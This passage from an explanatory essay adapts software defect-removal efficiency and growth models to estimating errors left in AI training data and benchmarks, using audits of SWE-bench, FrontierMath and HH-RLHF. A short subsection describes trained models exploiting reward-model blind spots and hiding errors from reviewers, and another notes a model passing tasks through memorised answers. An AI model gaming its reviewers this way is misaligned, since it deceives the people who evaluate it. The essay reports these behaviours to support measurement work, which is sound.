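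Capers Jones, a consultant who worked at IBM in the 1970s, did the most to spread the measure. In *Software Quality Metrics*, Jones (2012) says that IBM developed it in the early 1970s to compare inspections with testing, but in *Software Defect Removal Efficiency*, Jones (1996) had said that many top companies had used it since the 1960s. In a later article also called *Software Defect Removal Efficiency*, Jones (2011) puts the US average at about 85 per cent, with projects ranging from below 80 to about 99 per cent. He says his averages come from more than 13,000 projects. They vary with the origin of the defect, and are 95 per cent for coding defects, 77 per cent for requirements defects and 70 per cent for defects introduced by repairs.

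Outsiders can do little to check these figures. DevelopSense's *Facts and Figures in Software Engineering Research (Part 2)* is a software tester's account of trying and failing to trace the underlying defect totals through three of Jones's books. One book defines the total as the defects found, and a later one as the probable number of defects. Jones himself called such data clearly biased, because very few companies track defects precisely enough and those that do are among the best for quality. The account also compares slides from Jones's talks between 2000 and 2013 and finds the same figures throughout, although several titles promised a survey of the state of the art in the year of the talk. The 85 per cent is therefore better treated as an experienced consultant's rule of thumb than as a measured average.

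### Defects that surface after the window closes

Jones counts customer reports for 90 days, while the International Software Benchmark Standards Group, which also publishes efficiency figures, counts them for 30. According to Jones, customers find only about a fifth as many defects in 30 days as in 90. In the example, that would mean 20 reports instead of 100, and the same product's measured efficiency would be 900/920, or nearly 98 per cent.

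Ninety days may also be too short. If only 40 per cent of the escaped defects surface in that time, the 100 reports imply that 250 escaped. The team then removed 900 of 1,150 defects, or 78 per cent. More generally, if the team removed R defects, customers found F during the window, and a share s of the escaped defects surfaces in that time, then

corrected efficiency = R/(R + F/s).

A team can estimate s by fitting a growth model to the reports that arrive after release. In the Goel–Okumoto model, s = 1 − e^(−bT), where T is the exposure during the window. If customers use the product steadily and the average report arrives on day 41 of the 90-day window, the fit gives an s of 40 per cent.

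This estimate is very uncertain. The method used earlier for Tandem's Release 1 gives a 95 per cent interval that starts at about 143 escaped defects and has no upper limit, so the true efficiency could be anything below about 86 per cent. After a year of equally steady use, customers would have reported about 218 defects, and the interval for the efficiency would run from about 77 to 79 per cent. The correction would then be more reliable, but it would also matter less, because the uncorrected ratio would already have fallen to about 80 per cent.

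Use is rarely steady just after a release. Suppose a fifth of the 90-day reports arrive in the first 30 days, as Jones estimates, and the rest arrive evenly over the next 60. The average report then arrives on day 51, past the midpoint, so the model has no finite solution. Reports probably arrive late because customers are still installing the product, so the team should plot them against hours of customer use instead of days. Even then, the fitted total would leave out defects that customers almost never run into.

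A team can instead take the share from older products that it has followed for years. Kan says in *Software Quality Metrics Overview* that, in his experience, users and developers usually find more than 95 per cent of an operating system's defects within four years of release, and most of an application's within two. On an exponential curve that reaches 95 per cent after four years, only about 17 per cent would surface in the first 90 days. The 100 reports would then imply nearly 600 escaped defects and an efficiency of 60 per cent. That efficiency is probably too low, because easy defects surface sooner than a curve with a single discovery rate predicts. But the same two counts can give an efficiency of 90, 78 or 60 per cent, depending on what the team assumes about unreported defects.

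### Several checks in a row

Most teams use several checks in sequence, each of which works on the defects the previous one missed. If three checks each remove half of the defects that reach them, they leave 50, then 25, then 12.5 per cent of the original defects, so together they remove 87.5 per cent.

A team that measures each check separately on code that has not yet been checked may overestimate how many defects the checks will remove together, because they may all miss the same ones. Suppose a program has 100 coding defects and 100 requirements defects, and each check catches 80 per cent of the coding defects that reach it but only 20 per cent of the requirements defects. Any one check alone would remove half of the 200 defects. Three in a row would leave about 1 coding defect and 51 requirements defects, so they would remove only 74 per cent.

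Bloomfield and Guerra, in *Process Modelling to Support Dependability Arguments*, put this calculation into a general form called the barrier model:

N = Σᵢ Rᵢ Πⱼ (1 − Dⱼᵢ)

Here N is the number of defects that escape, Rᵢ is the number created at stage i of development, and Dⱼᵢ is the share of those defects that check j catches. The product covers only the checks from stage i onward. Bishop and Bloomfield's limit on the failure rate requires a value for N, which this model can provide.

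Bloomfield and Guerra tried the model on two projects at a company that makes safety-critical systems. For each phase, they first divided the number of defects found in that phase by the number found in that phase and all later phases. This gives an upper limit on efficiency because the denominator omits undiscovered defects, so they adjusted it using the model's estimate of how many remained. In the first project, the upper limits for code and design reviews were only about 30 per cent, compared with 40 to 90 per cent in other industrial data. The checks were about a tenth as effective against requirements defects as against other defects, so the model predicted that most escaped defects would come from the requirements.

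They then used the first project's rates to forecast the second. The model gave a 50 per cent chance that between 2 and 7 defects remained, and 5 turned up in the field. The result is encouraging, but it is a single forecast, and they had doubts about the accuracy of the second project's data.

The number of defects a team catches changes little with the quality of its checks. If three successive checks each catch 50 per cent of the defects that reach them, the team catches about 88 of every 100 defects. At 40 per cent each, it still catches about 78, but the number that escape rises from about 12 to 22. Catching the usual number of defects is therefore weak evidence that the checks worked as well as usual.

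Repairs complicate the calculation because some introduce new defects. In Jones's example of an imaginary program with 5,000 defects and four test stages, 7 per cent of repairs create a new defect. In his table, he subtracts the new defects from the number remaining at three of the stages instead of adding them.

| Stage | Efficiency | Remaining, Jones's table | Remaining, new defects added |
|---|---|---|---|
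| Unit test | 38% | 2,967 | 3,233 |
| Function test | 40% | 1,780 | 2,030 |
| Regression test | 35% | 1,114 | 1,369 |
| System test | 42% | 613 | 835 |

His overall efficiency of 85.32 per cent also doesn't follow his own definition. It matches 1 − 613/4,178, where 4,178 is the number of defects removed, but the definition gives 4,178/(4,178 + 613), or 87.2 per cent. Correcting both errors gives 84.3 per cent, so they nearly cancel.

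The measured efficiency of a single stage is often based on few defects. Course slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology warn that random variation can hide real differences when a stage or component has few defects. If a check catches 90 per cent of defects on average and only 20 defects reach it, its measured efficiency has a standard deviation of nearly 7 percentage points.

### When the ratio misleads

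Customers cannot report defects in a product they have not installed. DevelopSense describes a company that counted escaped defects for six months after each release. Its large corporate customers typically waited about a year before trying an update and up to two years before installing it everywhere. Bug reports arrived in large numbers only after that. Tandem's Release 2, which had the fewest users of its four releases, showed a similar pattern. Testers had caught 94 per cent of the defects known a year after release, compared with 75 per cent for Releases 1 and 3 and 82 per cent for Release 4.

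Krishnan's *Enhancing Defect Removal Efficiency Using Adoption Rate for Released Products* proposes multiplying defect removal efficiency by an adoption rate based on the number of customers and the time since release. Krishnan acknowledges that the result is no longer a percentage. A product can also score higher by gaining customers faster, even if its quality is unchanged.

To calculate the closely related defect detection percentage, Dorothy Graham (2008) simply divides by the defects found "so far" and lets the team choose the date, which makes it clear that the figure is provisional. She advises a team to start with a project that finished three to six months ago and compare later projects with it. The team then needs no industry benchmark, but the comparison is fair only if customers take up each release at a similar pace.

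The ratio also gives a misspelt label the same weight as a crash. Graham (2008) suggests calculating a separate figure for the one or two highest severity grades. This accounts for severity but not for the differences in frequency that Adams found at IBM.

Another weakness is that staff decide which reports count. DevelopSense reproduces a client's definition of its "defect escape rate", which counted only reports that were still open or that staff had marked as fixed, moved, a feature request or not worth fixing. Each business unit had a target, which gave its staff a reason to prefer other labels. In the running example, relabelling 20 of the 100 customer reports would raise the efficiency from 90 to 92 per cent, and the ratio would not show whether the new labels were right. The client also counted escapes from the date the previous version shipped, so, read literally, the definition included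 defects that testers found before the new version went on sale.

Fagan wanted to remove the temptation by forbidding managers to use inspection results to appraise programmers. He wrote that in three years he had not found a manager who had used them against anyone. However, his rule covers only inspections, and a company that sets targets for escaped defects has abandoned the principle behind it.

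Teams must also decide how to treat defects that they knew about but had not repaired by release. O'Reilly's *Post-Release Defect Removal*, a chapter Jones co-wrote, counts them as delivered to customers. By that count, if the team in the example found 900 of the 1,000 defects but left 50 of those unrepaired, it removed 850, so its efficiency was 85 per cent.

Even an accurate ratio measures how well the checks remove defects, not how many remain in the product. A team that introduces 500 defects and removes 400 scores 80 per cent, while a more careless team that introduces 1,000 and removes 900 scores 90 per cent, though both deliver 100 defects to customers. Jones's tables also give delivered defects per function point, a unit of program size. This figure would be the same for both products if they were the same size.

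### Dividing by hours of use

Some companies instead measure how often customers encounter defects. The main measure at the network equipment maker Cisco is the number of defects customers encounter per million hours of use (Rotella, Chulani and Goyal, *Predicting Field Reliability*). A defect that ten customers encounter counts ten times.

Suppose two teams each remove 900 defects before release. Customers of the first product then report 100 defects in 10 million hours of use, and customers of the second report 20 in 1 million hours. The second product has the higher removal efficiency, 98 per cent compared with 90, but its customers report defects twice as often, at 20 per million hours compared with 10.

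The unit used to measure usage also affects the result. Kan describes a measure that divides all the problems customers report, including their own mistakes, by the total number of months they have held licences. He warns that it looks extraordinarily good when sales are growing fast. Customers who have bought a licence but not yet installed the software add to the months without being able to report problems. Counting hours of actual use would exclude them.

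Neither rate gives the share of defects that the checks caught. Cisco estimates that share separately, by fitting an S-shaped growth curve to the defects found in testing and dividing the number found by the level the curve is approaching. This gives a kind of removal efficiency before any customer has the product. Rotella and colleagues put its error at about 4 percentage points when the share is between 60 and 85 per cent. They based most of that figure on comparisons between earlier estimates and the curve fitted at the end of testing, so it mainly measures how steady the estimates were. The final level could still be wrong.

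The link with customers' later experience is better evidence. Among seven releases of one product, the one with the highest estimated share of defects found, 89 per cent, had 8.7 defects per million hours, and the one with the lowest, 66 per cent, had 16.5. The pattern is weaker among the releases in between, where one with 73 per cent found had a rate of 9.3 and one with 78 per cent had 14.1. Across all seven, the share found accounts for about half the variation in the rate. In the paper's graph for the same product, it accounts for 79 per cent, perhaps because the graph includes other releases.

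## Whether errors in approved AI training data meet the conditions

Extrapolating from counts of 80, 40 and 20 new errors in approved examples requires the same conditions as it does in software, and reviewers must also agree on what counts as an error. Training data can violate all of these conditions. Some violations make the estimate too low and others make it too high, so the developer cannot correct it just by adding a safety margin.

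### How a stored example comes under examination

Running a program can trigger a defect, but an error in an approved training example usually stays hidden until someone re-reads the example or investigates a misbehaving model. Training rarely reveals the error, because a model learns from a wrong grade in the same way as from a right one.

If nobody re-reads a dataset for six months, a discovery curve plotted against dates is flat over that period, and a growth model fitted to it will underestimate how many errors remain.

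The number of examples read is a better measure of exposure, but a single pass through the data still gives no useful curve. Suppose a dataset has 500 errors, and reviewers re-read a different random fifth of it each month and catch 80 per cent of the errors they come across. They find about 80 errors a month for five months, by which time they have read everything. The curve is a straight line, so a growth model can't reliably estimate the total, although only 100 errors remain. The curve bends only if reviewers go back to examples they have already read, where fewer errors are left to find.

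Model failures reveal labelling errors unevenly. *AutoNLU* (2021), which describes a system for diagnosing faults in language-understanding software, calls labelling errors a surprisingly common cause of bugs. The system flags a possible labelling error when a sentence that caused trouble also appears word for word in the training set, the two copies have conflicting labels, and the model is at least 90 per cent confident. This rule would miss a wrong label on a sentence that no user ever repeats.

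Tasks with tests are the training data most similar to running software, because every attempt during training runs the tests. But an engineer has more reason to investigate a task that the model never passes than one it passes easily, so tests that accept bad solutions are more likely to go unnoticed than tests that reject good ones.

### A changing stock of errors

Developers keep adding examples to their training sets. If, for example, reviewers find half of the remaining errors each month and new examples then add 20 more, discoveries settle at 20 a month, with 40 errors present before each review and 20 after it. The curve of cumulative discoveries becomes a straight line and the fitted total grows without limit, so the estimate is far too high. If reviewers re-read only the original examples, the estimate is too low for the enlarged dataset because it omits errors in the new examples.

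The number of errors in a dataset can change even when the examples don't. *AutoNLU* reports that developers often update the set of permitted labels faster than they update the annotation guidelines. Some labels that were correct under the old set become errors under the new one, and reviewers with outdated instructions keep approving them. An engineer who knows when such a change happened can split the discovery record at that date, as Wood did when new code arrived at Tandem, but a gradual change gives no single date at which to split it.

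### Errors with a common cause

One faulty guideline can produce hundreds of similar errors. If graders must accept any answer that cites a source, perhaps 300 false answers with citations will pass. Reviewers who follow the same guideline will not flag them later. The discovery curve flattens as the unrelated errors run out, and the estimate is 300 too low. When someone questions the guideline, reviewers may find all 300 within days. The curve then jumps, and a model fitted to it may overestimate the total by a wide margin or give no estimate.

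Linked errors also make the usual intervals too narrow. If the expected number of further discoveries is 100 and they are independent, the standard deviation is 10. If they surface in groups of 25, the expected number of groups is 4, with a standard deviation of 2 groups, or 50 errors. Counting each cause once would restore some independence, but the developer would then be estimating the number of undiscovered causes instead of the number of bad examples.

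### Searches aimed at suspicious examples

Re-reading takes a lot of work, so developers direct reviewers to the examples most likely to be wrong. Peters, Hashemi and Rae (2023) studied this at Apple in *Generalizable Error Modeling for Search Relevance Data Annotation Tasks*, using 42,611 human ratings from a programme that produces training and evaluation data for search systems. Experts had checked every rating and found about 10 per cent wrong. The researchers trained a model to predict which ratings were wrong from clues such as the annotator's past accuracy and the time spent on the task.

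For music searches, the first 100 ratings on the model's list were more than four times as likely to be wrong as ratings picked at random. Checking in that order would catch 80 per cent of the errors in about 3,000 audits, compared with 5,000 in random order. The test set had 6,151 music ratings, so errors would turn up about four times as often in the first 3,000 audits as in the rest.

Reviewing the most suspicious examples first saves money but makes the discovery curve unreliable. Suppose 10,000 examples contain 1,000 errors, and reviewers read them in that order in batches of 1,000. The first three batches yield 400, 200 and 100 errors. A growth model predicts 100 more, but the 7,000 unread examples contain 300, spread evenly. The next batch would not reveal the mistake, because the model predicts 50 errors and reviewers would find about 43. They would also find about 43 in every later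 batch, while the model's predictions would keep halving.

Peters and colleagues warn of a bias in the other direction. Applying the error rate among the audited examples to the whole dataset overestimates the overall rate. In the example, extrapolating from the first batch alone would give 4,000 errors. They also point out that a detector that works by predicting the right label will miss an error when it makes the same mistake as the annotators.

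### Disagreement about what an error is

Whether a sum is wrong doesn't depend on who checks it, but two careful reviewers may disagree about which of two replies is better. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which treats each label as a noisy measurement, allows the "true" label to differ between annotators on subjective tasks. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that annotators in two public datasets often gave inconsistent preferences for similar prompts. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), an AI model guided by human judgements relabelled comparisons that people had already verified. The new labels matched the old ones 87 per cent of the time on objective questions and 77 per cent on subjective ones.

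Contested examples can produce a regular discovery curve. If 2,000 comparisons are so close that a reviewer is equally likely to choose either reply, reviewers will overturn about 1,000 of them in the first re-review, 500 that nobody had flagged before in the second, and another 250 in the third. The growth model correctly predicts a total of 2,000, but that total includes every debatable example. As an estimate of errors, it is too high by the number of examples the developer would, on reflection, have left alone.

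False alarms inflate the estimate even when the right answer is clear. In *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)*, Chung, Krishnan and Kraska (2016) simulated workers who looked for 100 duplicates among 1,000 pairs of records and missed one duplicate in ten. A statistical estimator based on the number of duplicates marked only once put the total at almost exactly 100. When the workers also wrongly marked 1 per cent of the non-duplicate pairs, the estimate rose to 131. Errors marked only once are a sign that others remain unseen, but false alarms are usually marked only once too, and the estimator counts both in the same way.

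### SWE-bench Verified

The best public records of data that was approved and later re-audited by others come from evaluation sets, which developers use to measure models and don't normally intend to train on. Evaluation tasks often have the same form as training tasks with tests. But outsiders can examine a public evaluation set and rarely see a company's training data, so the error rates in the two may differ.

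SWE-bench is a set of programming tasks from open-source projects. A model receives a program and a description of a problem, and hidden tests check whether the model's fix works. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the tasks. Three people rated each task separately, and a severe objection from any one was enough to reject it. This process removed 68.3 per cent, or about 1,160 tasks, mostly because the tests might fail correct solutions or the description was too vague. OpenAI released 500 of the tasks that passed.

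In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 of those 500 tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they raised. The audit found material flaws in 82 tasks (59.4 per cent). In 49 of them, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need, such as a particular function name. In 26, the tests checked for features that the task description did not mention. The other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

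If we count every rejected task as a defect removed, the screening had a removal efficiency of

1,160/(1,160 + 82) ≈ 93 per cent

over the 18 months between release and audit. Yet at least 16 per cent of the approved tasks were flawed. The original set was so bad that even an efficient screening left many flaws.

The 93 per cent efficiency is probably too high. OpenAI says the screening was likely overzealous, so some of the 1,160 rejected tasks were probably sound. If half were sound, the efficiency falls to 88 per cent. The 82 flawed tasks are also a minimum, because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks.

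The audited tasks were not a random sample either. OpenAI chose the ones that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. Tests that reject correct solutions make a model fail, so this selection favoured tasks with such tests. Applying the 59.4 per cent to all 500 tasks would give 297 flawed tasks and an efficiency of 80 per cent, which is almost certainly too pessimistic. But the selection also left out tasks whose tests accept wrong solutions, because those tasks look easy.

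Memorised answers can hide flaws too. A later OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one case, its reasoning included memorised information from the release notes of the program it was repairing. A search that relies on a model's failures to find faulty tasks would miss a faulty task if the model had memorised what the tests required.

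### SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath

OpenAI responded to the audit by recommending another set, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation five months later, in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. After AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, a researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review put the number at 249, about a quarter more. The two reviews disagreed most about tests that let incomplete solutions pass, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all 731 tasks and the agents in 4.1 per cent.

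Neither figure includes flaws in the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag. We also cannot calculate a removal efficiency for SWE-bench Pro, because OpenAI does not say how many candidate tasks were rejected before release.

OpenAI traces many of the flaws in both sets to a common cause. The tests came from real software projects, where programmers wrote them to check one particular change, not to judge every possible solution. Collecting tasks this way creates the linked-error problem.

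FrontierMath shows that expert approval does not prevent a high error rate. It is a set of mathematics problems that specialists wrote and vetted, and a typical one takes a researcher several hours. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch AI believed most of these errors were genuine. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42 per cent of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The change log lists 135 corrections and 12 removals from the original 350 problems. The affected share was 43 per cent in the three easier tiers and 38 per cent in the hardest.

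### Smooth decline or sudden jumps

Before OpenAI's audit, Brand and Denain (2025) estimated the error rate of SWE-bench Verified in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*. They inspected 40 of the tasks that none of five leading systems had solved and judged 14 invalid. They applied this rate to the other unsolved tasks, and then to those that only one or two systems had solved, and concluded that 5 to 10 per cent of the whole set was flawed.

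| Evaluation set | Date | Who or what searched | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | June 2025 | Two researchers, 40 unsolved tasks | 14, implying 25 to 50 of 500 |
| SWE-bench Verified | February 2026 | At least six engineers per task, 138 tasks | 82 |
| SWE-bench Pro | July 2026 | Automated filter, then AI agents and a researcher | 200 of 731 |
| SWE-bench Pro | July 2026 | Same filter, then five engineers per task | 249 of 731 |
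| FrontierMath | May 2026 | AI-assisted review, before human checks | About a third of 350 |
| FrontierMath | June 2026 | Corrected version released | 147 of 350 |

OpenAI found 82 flawed tasks, while the highest earlier estimate was 50. It also found a larger share of flawed tasks than Brand and Denain, 59 per cent compared with 35. Brand and Denain had looked only at tasks that every system failed, while OpenAI included tasks that o3 sometimes solved, which would be expected to have fewer flaws. Most likely, OpenAI's engineers detected more flaws or counted more kinds of problem as flaws. Brand and Denain say they were deliberately strict in judging tasks, and that looser criteria would put the rate closer to 5 per cent, so the two teams may have differed about what counts as a flaw. Brand and Denain also rejected another group's view that a task is defective if its description suggests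 a solution, since real bug reports often do.

In all of these records, discoveries came in large batches, whenever someone organised a search or adopted a better detector, rather than declining smoothly. OpenAI began its first audit because the best scores on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI also says that flaws are easier to detect than they were even a short time ago, because AI models can inspect tasks in far more depth. When detectors improve, a curve built from older discoveries gives too low an estimate, as it did for the speed of discovery in Firefox.

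Errors in these sets might still follow a growth curve despite the jumps. Seeing a steady decline would require re-reviewing the same tasks several times by the same method, and nobody did that.

### Audits of training data

Researchers have also audited preference comparisons that developers use for training. They have made several attempts with HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two replies.

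| Work | How it identified errors | Share of HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| *RLTHF* (2025) | Comparisons where a model preferred the other reply | 25% |
| *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) | Statistical estimate of label noise | 39% |
| *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) | AI model's verdict on randomly chosen test comparisons | 18% |

*RLTHF* (2025) reversed the labels that its model disagreed with and treated the result as correct. A language model trained on the reversed labels improved more than one trained on the originals, which suggests that many of the reversals were corrections but does not show that all were. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flagged about 125,000 of 321,600 comparisons. It estimated the noise at 48 per cent in another public set, SHP, 3.6 per cent in HelpSteer and 1.4 per cent in PKU-SafeRLHF.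 Because these estimates vary so widely, a developer cannot rely on a typical error rate taken from someone else's data.

*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) gives a reason to distrust counts of disagreements as a measure of label errors. In the HH-RLHF test set, trained models disagreed with the human choice about 37 per cent of the time, but another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the human label to be wrong in only 18.4 per cent of a random selection. Perhaps half of the disagreements were therefore close calls or mistakes by the trained models. The paper also ranked comparisons by how suspicious they looked, and 31.5 per cent of those flagged had wrong labels, so here too a targeted search overstated the overall rate.

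*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports a similar check on other preference datasets. A separate reward model scored the rejected reply higher than the chosen one in a noticeable number of cases, including in HelpSteer, where the labels came from people.

The 18, 25 and 39 per cent figures are single measurements by different detectors, not successive points on one curve. We cannot add them up without knowing which comparisons they share.

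No published study appears to fit a reliability growth model to errors found in approved training data. The nearest use in AI is in self-driving cars. The 2021 review *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes work that fitted growth models, including Musa–Okumoto, to records of disengagements on Californian roads, when the automated system stops driving and a person takes over. Disengagements are failures of a running system, so they resemble ordinary software failures more than wrong labels in a file. According to the review, it is also doubtful that an AI system becomes perfectly reliable after endless testing. The review cites a proposal to combine two failure processes, one with a declining rate and one with a constant rate.

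The closest published method for errors in data is the estimator that Chung and colleagues tested. Like a growth model, it extrapolates from diminishing returns, but it uses how often workers rediscover the same error and ignores when they first found it.

### Training a model to win approval

Training a model to produce replies that reviewers approve of discourages only the errors that reviewers notice. A convincing wrong answer may even earn a better grade than an honest but hesitant one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists annotators' preference for fluent wrong answers as a common source of error in preference data. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* describes how the main model can raise its score by exploiting the reward model's blind spots, without writing better replies.

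The effect on a discovery record could be large. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 replies, in which reviewers catch 90 per cent of obvious errors and 20 per cent of subtle ones.

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Caught | Wrongly approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 10 | 83 | 17 |
| After training, errors better hidden | 10 | 30 | 15 | 25 |
| After training, better replies | 16 | 2 | 15 | 3 |

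The reviewers catch 15 errors in both of the later cases, so they cannot tell from that count whether they missed 25 errors or 3. If the same people reviewed the approved data again, they would find about 10 of the 17 errors wrongly approved before training, but only about 6 of the 25 in the case where errors are better hidden. A developer who re-reviewed each new batch this way would see discoveries fall by 40 per cent while the number of wrongly approved errors rose by almost half.

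A flattening discovery curve may mean that the data have improved or that the remaining errors are harder to detect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds that a trained model may write replies unlike any that the reward model learned from, so a detector that worked well on earlier replies may not work on the new ones. This problem arises only when developers add the trained model's new replies to the data, because later training cannot change the errors in a frozen dataset.

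### Frozen data under steady re-review

In some respects a frozen dataset suits a growth model better than a program does. Its total number of errors stays constant as long as the guidelines do not change. Correcting one label does not usually break another example, whereas Jones assumed that 7 per cent of software repairs introduce a new defect. Each example can have its own number, so the developer can recognise repeat discoveries immediately, without spending weeks sorting reports as Tandem's staff did. The developer can also measure exposure directly by counting how many times reviewers have read each example.

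The reviewers must also keep working in the same way. If people of similar skill repeatedly review random selections under the same instructions, and the questions have settled answers, a falling yield means that fewer detectable errors are left. Chung and colleagues tried something close to this with paid workers on lists of restaurants, products and addresses with a known number of errors. Their preferred estimator, which allows for workers' mistakes, approached the true total on all three lists, though it overestimated at first on the addresses. These were simple records, not AI training data, but checking an arithmetic answer seems comparable.

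Under those conditions, the developer with counts of 80, 40 and 20 could reasonably expect the same reviewers to find about 20 more errors. That estimate would still exclude errors those reviewers almost never notice, and Chung and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own estimator.

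## Estimating the errors left in an approved dataset

A developer who wants to estimate the errors left in approved examples has to plan the re-review before it starts. People who are only correcting a dataset tend to record just their fixes, but an estimate also requires a record of the readings in which they found no errors. It also requires a second check by stronger reviewers, because a projection from one group's discoveries covers only the errors that group can find.

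### Running the re-review

The developer first freezes a copy of the dataset and the guidelines that define an error, and gives every example a permanent number. Examples approved later go into a new batch, and a change in the guidelines starts a new record. Corrections go into a separate working copy, which the developer can use for training. The frozen copy keeps its wrong labels so a later reviewer can find the same error again. A discovery curve counts only the first time each error is found, but some other estimators use the repeats.

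Every reading then gets a line in the log, with the example's number, the date, the reviewer and a verdict of right, wrong or undecided. If the reviewer is an AI model, the line also includes the model's version and instructions.

A re-review should count undecided questions separately, because counting them as correct hides the range of possible error rates. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes a re-review of 1,047 test questions about medical calculations, in which AI models worked out the answers afresh. At least 27.3 per cent of the original answers were probably wrong, but on another 160 questions the models did not agree well enough to give a verdict. If all 160 of those answers were also wrong, the share would be 43 per cent.

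In each round, reviewers read every example in the batch once, in random order and without seeing earlier verdicts. The developer keeps a separate curve for each approval batch and each detector. Before the first round, the developer randomly selects examples for experts to read at the end, and does not tell the ordinary reviewers which ones.

### An invented case with three batches

Suppose a developer has three batches of 10,000 approved examples and starts re-reviewing one more batch each month. The figures in this case are invented.

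| Batch | New errors, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Found so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | 15 | 105 |
| B | 80 | 40 | – | 120 |
| C | 50 | – | – | 50 |

If the developer pooled the batches, the monthly totals would be 60, 110 and 105, with no sign of a decline. The separate rows show that discoveries halved each time reviewers went back to a batch.

Insurers have a similar problem, because customers report some accidents years after they happen. They usually use the chain-ladder method, which openacttexts' *Chapter 14 Loss Reserving* explains. The insurer gives each accident year a row, works out how much the older rows grew from one year to the next, and applies the same growth to the newer rows. In the textbook's example, total payments grow by a factor of 1.4925 in the second year, so a new row at 5,676 should reach 8,471. The method can also estimate the number of claims,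 including those not yet reported.

For the training data, each row is a batch and each column is a round. Batches A and B together had 140 known errors after one round and 210 after two, a growth factor of 210/140 = 1.5. Only batch A has had a third round, which raised its total from 90 to 105, a factor of 1.167. Batch B should therefore reach 120 × 1.167 = 140 by its third round, and batch C should reach 50 × 1.5 × 1.167 = 87.5.

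| Batch | Found so far | Projected by round 3 | Projected total if halving continues | Still to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 105 | 105 | 120 | 15 |
| B | 120 | 140 | 160 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 87.5 | 100 | 50 |
| All | 275 | 332.5 | 380 | 105 |

No batch has had a fourth round, so the step from 332.5 to 380 assumes that discoveries will go on halving. That assumed tail accounts for 47.5 of the 105 errors still to find. The tail matters much more here, where the last growth factor is 1.167, than in the textbook's ten-year example, where it is 1.001. *One-year reserve risk including a tail factor* (2011) extends the factors another way, by subtracting 1 from each, taking logarithms and continuing them in a straight line. With 1.5 and 1.167, that gives a tail of 28 errors instead of 47.5, and leaves 86 to find instead of 105. A straight line always fits two points, so we can't tell from the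 record which tail is better.

Mack (1993), in *Distribution-Free Calculation of the Standard Error of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates*, set out the method's assumptions. The expected growth between two columns must be the same for every row, and the rows must be independent. A major change in how an insurer handles claims can break the independence, because it affects several accident years at once. A new team of reviewers in the third month would do the same here, since it would affect the third round of batch A, the second of batch B and the first of batch C.

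Mack also warns that estimates for the newest rows are very sensitive to chance variation. Batch C accounts for almost half of the 105, and its estimate is based on a single count. Mack's formula for the standard error measures how much growth differs between rows, so it is little help with three batches. The invented batches A and B grew by exactly the same factor in the first step, so the formula gives no variation there. Only one batch has data for the next step, so there is no other growth to compare it with.

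The randomness of the counts gives a rough substitute. If they vary as Poisson counts do, the estimate of 105 has a standard deviation of about 25, and most of that comes from the count of 15 errors in batch A's third round. If reviewers had found 20 there, which could easily have happened by chance, the estimate would have been 132. Like Mack's formula, this calculation assumes the model is right.

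### What experts find in a random sample

After the rounds, experts read 1,000 examples chosen at random from the 29,725 that nobody had flagged, and find 12 errors. That implies

12/1,000 × 29,725 ≈ 357

errors among the unflagged examples, or 345 once the developer has corrected the 12. The 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 185 to 620.

If 105 errors were left, as projected, the developer would expect three or four in the sample, and the chance of experts finding 12 or more would be about 3 in 10,000. Even if 155 were left, two standard deviations above the projection, the chance of finding 12 or more would be below 1 per cent.

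The most likely reason for the gap is that experts notice errors that the ordinary reviewers almost never would. The projection may still be a good forecast of what those reviewers would find in further rounds, but it is a poor guide to how many errors the dataset contains. By the experts' standard, there were about 632 errors at the start, and the reviewers found 44 per cent of them. The reviewers' discovery curve suggests that they found 72 per cent.

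The experts may instead have counted debatable examples as errors. The developer can check by mixing the 12 examples back into the ordinary reviewers' work. If the reviewers catch about half, as they do with errors in general, the problem is in the projection. If they catch one or two but accept the other corrections once someone explains them, they are missing real errors. If they still disagree after the explanation, the developer needs to settle the guidelines before anyone counts further.

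A similar gap appeared in BIRD, a benchmark that tests whether AI models can turn plain-language questions into database queries. *SALUS* (2026) reports that a manual check of 200 tasks, chosen at random from 1,534, found errors in 68. BIRD's maintainers also reviewed the tasks manually, and in November 2025 they released an update that changed 21 of those 68. The update therefore fixed at most 31 per cent of the faulty tasks in the sample, and the maintainers could not have learned this from their own list of corrections.

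*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) examined ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because an image classifier got them wrong. One person labelled a sample without seeing any model's output and could decide on 140 photographs, 14 of which had a wrong label. Two AI judges, whose verdicts counted only when they agreed, had found just one of the 14. The same pair had found 68 per cent of wrong labels in an earlier test on other photographs, so a detector's success rate on one dataset may not carry over to another.

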